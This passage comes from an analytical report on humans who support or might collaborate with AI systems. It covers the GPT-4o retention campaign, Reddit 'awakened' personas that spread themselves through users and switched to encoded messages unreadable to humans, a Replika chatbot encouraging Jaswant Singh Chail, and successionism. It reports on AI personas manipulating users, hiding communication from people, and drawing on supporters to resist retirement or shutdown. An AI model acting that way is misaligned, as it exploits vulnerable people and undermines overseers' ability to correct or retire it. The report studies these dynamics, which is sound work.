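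Companies often bring back a product when paying customers complain, so the success of the first campaign doesn't show that GPT-4o had any unusual power over people. That success could still matter for safety, because a misaligned model with devoted users would be harder to retire. Lopez worries that future models will have learned that the tactic works.

Some supporters may have gone much further than signing petitions. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, says that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words. A forum post is weak evidence for such a serious claim. Even if the claim is true, we can infer little from it about the people who only asked to keep a product they liked.

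### Spreading messages for a persona

Lopez manually reviewed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found that from April 2025 many users reported having "awakened" a personality in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o. They introduced it to others online, posted long manifestos it had written, and spread prompts meant to produce similar personalities in other people's chatbots. Many of the texts were about spirals, consciousness and recursion. Some users eventually let the AI write nearly all their comments.

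In one exchange, two personas switched to an encoding that people can't read without a decoder. The users whose accounts carried the conversation presumably no longer knew what it said, which would make them unwitting helpers in a small way, even though they had chosen to support the personas. Lopez decoded the messages and found that they endorsed non-violence and the preservation of life. Other personas produced plans for a successor to present-day civilisation, which she considered silly and unrealistic.

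Lopez calls most of these relationships parasitic because she thinks the personas reinforce their users' false beliefs. She doubts most of the personas are malicious and suspects the behaviour emerged without anyone intending it. *Persona Parasitology*, a later forum post, points out that accounts of these personas have mostly been descriptive, and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

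She guesses that the most susceptible people are those who use cannabis or psychedelics heavily, those with a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and those interested in mysticism. She doesn't list distrust of institutions, but she had no way to measure it from people's posts. She also had no comparison group, so she can't show that any of these traits is more common among the personas' followers than among other people who post a lot about AI.

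The scale is also uncertain. Lopez gives a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users, so if 2,000 of the accounts fitted the pattern, they would be about one in 95,000 of those users. Her sample would miss people who were devoted to a persona but never posted about it, and some of the accounts she found may have belonged to people who were playing along.

One reader objected that Lopez had studied the texts closely but not the people who spread them. For people who believed that a sentient being needed their help, posting strange messages for it would be a fairly ordinary kind of altruism, even if they were mistaken. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity explained much of their behaviour, but thought the AI had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Another reader suspected that they had often had this sense of importance already. Neither explanation requires a grievance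 against the state, though someone who felt overlooked by society might especially enjoy being chosen by an AI.

Their loyalty was often fragile. According to Lopez, people usually broke away when the AI told them too blatant a lie, and the phenomenon declined noticeably in August 2025, probably because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. A misaligned AI that relied on such followers would risk losing them whenever it was caught lying or its developer changed the product.

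### The crossbow at Windsor

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent the previous three weeks talking to a chatbot girlfriend called Sarai on the app Replika. He received nine years in prison and a further five on licence (Lee, 2023, *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*).

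Chail's grievance predated his involvement with an AI system. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives his main stated motive as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when troops under British command shot hundreds of unarmed Indians. He told a psychiatrist that he had made his plan in early 2021 to give his life purpose. Around then he applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, partly to get closer to the royal family. Another psychiatrist thought that his failure to get in became a grievance too, and that the story about avenging an injustice was partly a way to make sense of his despair.

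The judge found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill, and that he was psychotic by the day of the offence and may have been since September. One of the three psychiatrists didn't think he had been psychotic at all.

Chail joined Replika on 2 December, more than three weeks after he bought the crossbow, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea. But it did encourage him. Krook quotes it calling his purpose "very wise", and it reassured him when he asked about going after his target early. Chail also hoped to be with Sarai after his death, which made dying more attractive. However, the chatbot had also told him that his purpose was to live, and he told police that he gave himself up when he remembered this.

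Two psychiatrists thought the chatbot had encouraged him or might have strengthened his intentions. The judge's sentencing remarks contain no finding that its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, although Krook writes that the judge found this.

Chail brought his own plan to kill the Queen to a chatbot that mostly agreed with him and had no apparent interest in her death, so he wasn't acting for an AI. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can fail to discourage an aggrieved and isolated person from violence, but much weaker evidence that an AI could get such a person to drop his own cause and serve a different one.

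### Wanting AI to replace humanity

Successionists, some of them prominent, believe that AI should eventually replace humanity, or at least that this would be nothing to regret. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay that quotes Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning. Sutton compared AI systems to children and suggested that nobody would want to be able to switch off a child for misbehaving. If humanity were really holding the universe back from being as good as it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues for building a "worthy successor" to humankind. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled Google's co-founder Larry Page saying in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

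Successionists argue mainly that minds matter whatever they are made of. If future AI systems could have richer lives than people, preferring humans just because they are human would look like prejudice. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form", so if they inherited the world, it would be a continuation of humanity rather than its defeat. Some successionists add that the change is inevitable.

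Even someone who accepts that an AI's experiences could matter as much as a person's can oppose AI replacing humanity. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, and even if AIs are like humanity's children, parents don't usually expect their children to eliminate them. Kulveit (2025) also objects in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would take force or trickery.

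Kulveit is mainly interested in why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought that machines will make human achievements obsolete, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves these tensions by letting builders see themselves as heroes and the outcome as something to welcome. Kulveit expects the pressure to adopt it to be strongest among people close to AI development. AI systems could add to that pressure, since personas that claim to be conscious and to deserve rights may be better at getting people to support and copy them.

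One reader complained that Kulveit had psychoanalysed his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. The criticism is fair. Kulveit's account is plausible, but he offers no data showing that successionists feel more of this tension than their colleagues do. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier says the few people who hold such views have "stations of great influence". That would fit Kulveit's prediction, but it is one well-connected person's impression.

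Successionism has little to do with anger at a government. Sutton's argument would apply equally to a country with honest courts and a popular parliament, because he objects to the idea that humans must remain in charge forever. Kulveit lists contempt for humanity among the belief's ingredients, and failing institutions might make that contempt more appealing. But the best-known proponents have done very well under existing institutions, so repairing those institutions would probably not change their minds.

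Successionists would not necessarily help a misaligned AI either. Faggella wants a worthy successor, and he presumably would not consider an AI worthy if it took over to do something pointless. Like Nathan Laatsch, a successionist might help only an outsider he admired.

### Advocacy and collaboration

Wanting legal protection for AI systems doesn't by itself make someone a collaborator. Animals can't ask for legal protection, but legislatures already protect them, and campaigners won much of that protection through petitions and lawsuits. If there is a real chance that some AI systems can suffer, asking for similar laws is ordinary politics. The people who ask may be wrong, but they leave the decision to voters, legislators and judges. Lopez finds much of what the personas do harmful, but she is most comfortable with their campaigns for AI rights, which she considers mostly honest and a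 legitimate way for an unhappy group to improve its situation. Kulveit thinks successionism is dangerous but also calls flat denials that AI systems could matter morally "unsound".

This report's definition of a human collaborator covers some of these campaigners. Someone who supported a law in good faith would have been an unwitting helper if a misaligned AI benefited from it. But that term describes the effect of what she did, and doesn't imply that she was disloyal or that anyone should have stopped her.

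Under English criminal law, Krook explains, an accessory to a crime must have encouraged or assisted it, intended to do so, and known the facts that made it criminal. An AI can't legally commit a crime, so this test applies to an AI's advocates only by analogy. By that standard, an advocate becomes a knowing collaborator when she helps a misaligned AI gain or keep power that no lawful authority has given it, and understands that she is doing so.

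Two people could therefore believe the same thing about an AI and only one of them be a collaborator. One might publicly ask a company not to shut down a model that she thinks is conscious. The other might secretly copy it to a server outside the company's control, knowing that it had deceived its developers. Lemoine broke his employer's rules, but he argued his case under his own name, and other people could reject it. If he had disabled the controls on LaMDA to protect it, he would have taken that decision away from them.

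Secrecy and threats are good warning signs because both prevent other people from judging a request on its merits. A legislator who receives a letter from a constituent should be able to find out whether the constituent wrote it or passed it on for an AI. But using an AI to write a letter doesn't by itself make someone a collaborator, since many people now do this for all kinds of causes.

Lawful advocacy for AI systems could make a misaligned one much harder to control, for example if it led a legislature to give them a right not to be switched off. That is a good reason to argue against such a right, or to make exceptions to it. But treating its supporters as traitors could backfire, as suspicion of whole groups did in the Syrian army. Moderate advocates who could no longer get a hearing might become more sympathetic to the few willing to act secretly.

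### The cases that reach the public

These examples can't show how common support for AI systems is, because each became known for being unusual. Journalists wrote about Lemoine because he went public. An engineer who felt the same but did nothing, or who quietly helped a model, would not have made the news. Chail's conversations became public because the police arrested him, whereas a chatbot that talks someone out of an attack rarely leads to a court case.

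Selection could also distort the apparent role of distrust. Suppose a fraction $a$ of an AI's sympathisers distrust the institutions around them. If these people have a chance $v_1$ of becoming publicly known and the other sympathisers have a chance $v_0$, the share of distrustful people among the known cases is

$$\frac{a\,v_1}{a\,v_1+(1-a)\,v_0}$$

If 30 percent of sympathisers are distrustful and they are four times as likely as the rest to go to the press, they will make up 63 percent of the known cases. If they are half as likely as the rest to become known, because they hide what they do, they will make up only 18 percent.

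AI companies could learn more from their own records. When a company retires a model, it could note how many employees object, how many of them use the official channels, and whether anyone tries to keep a copy.
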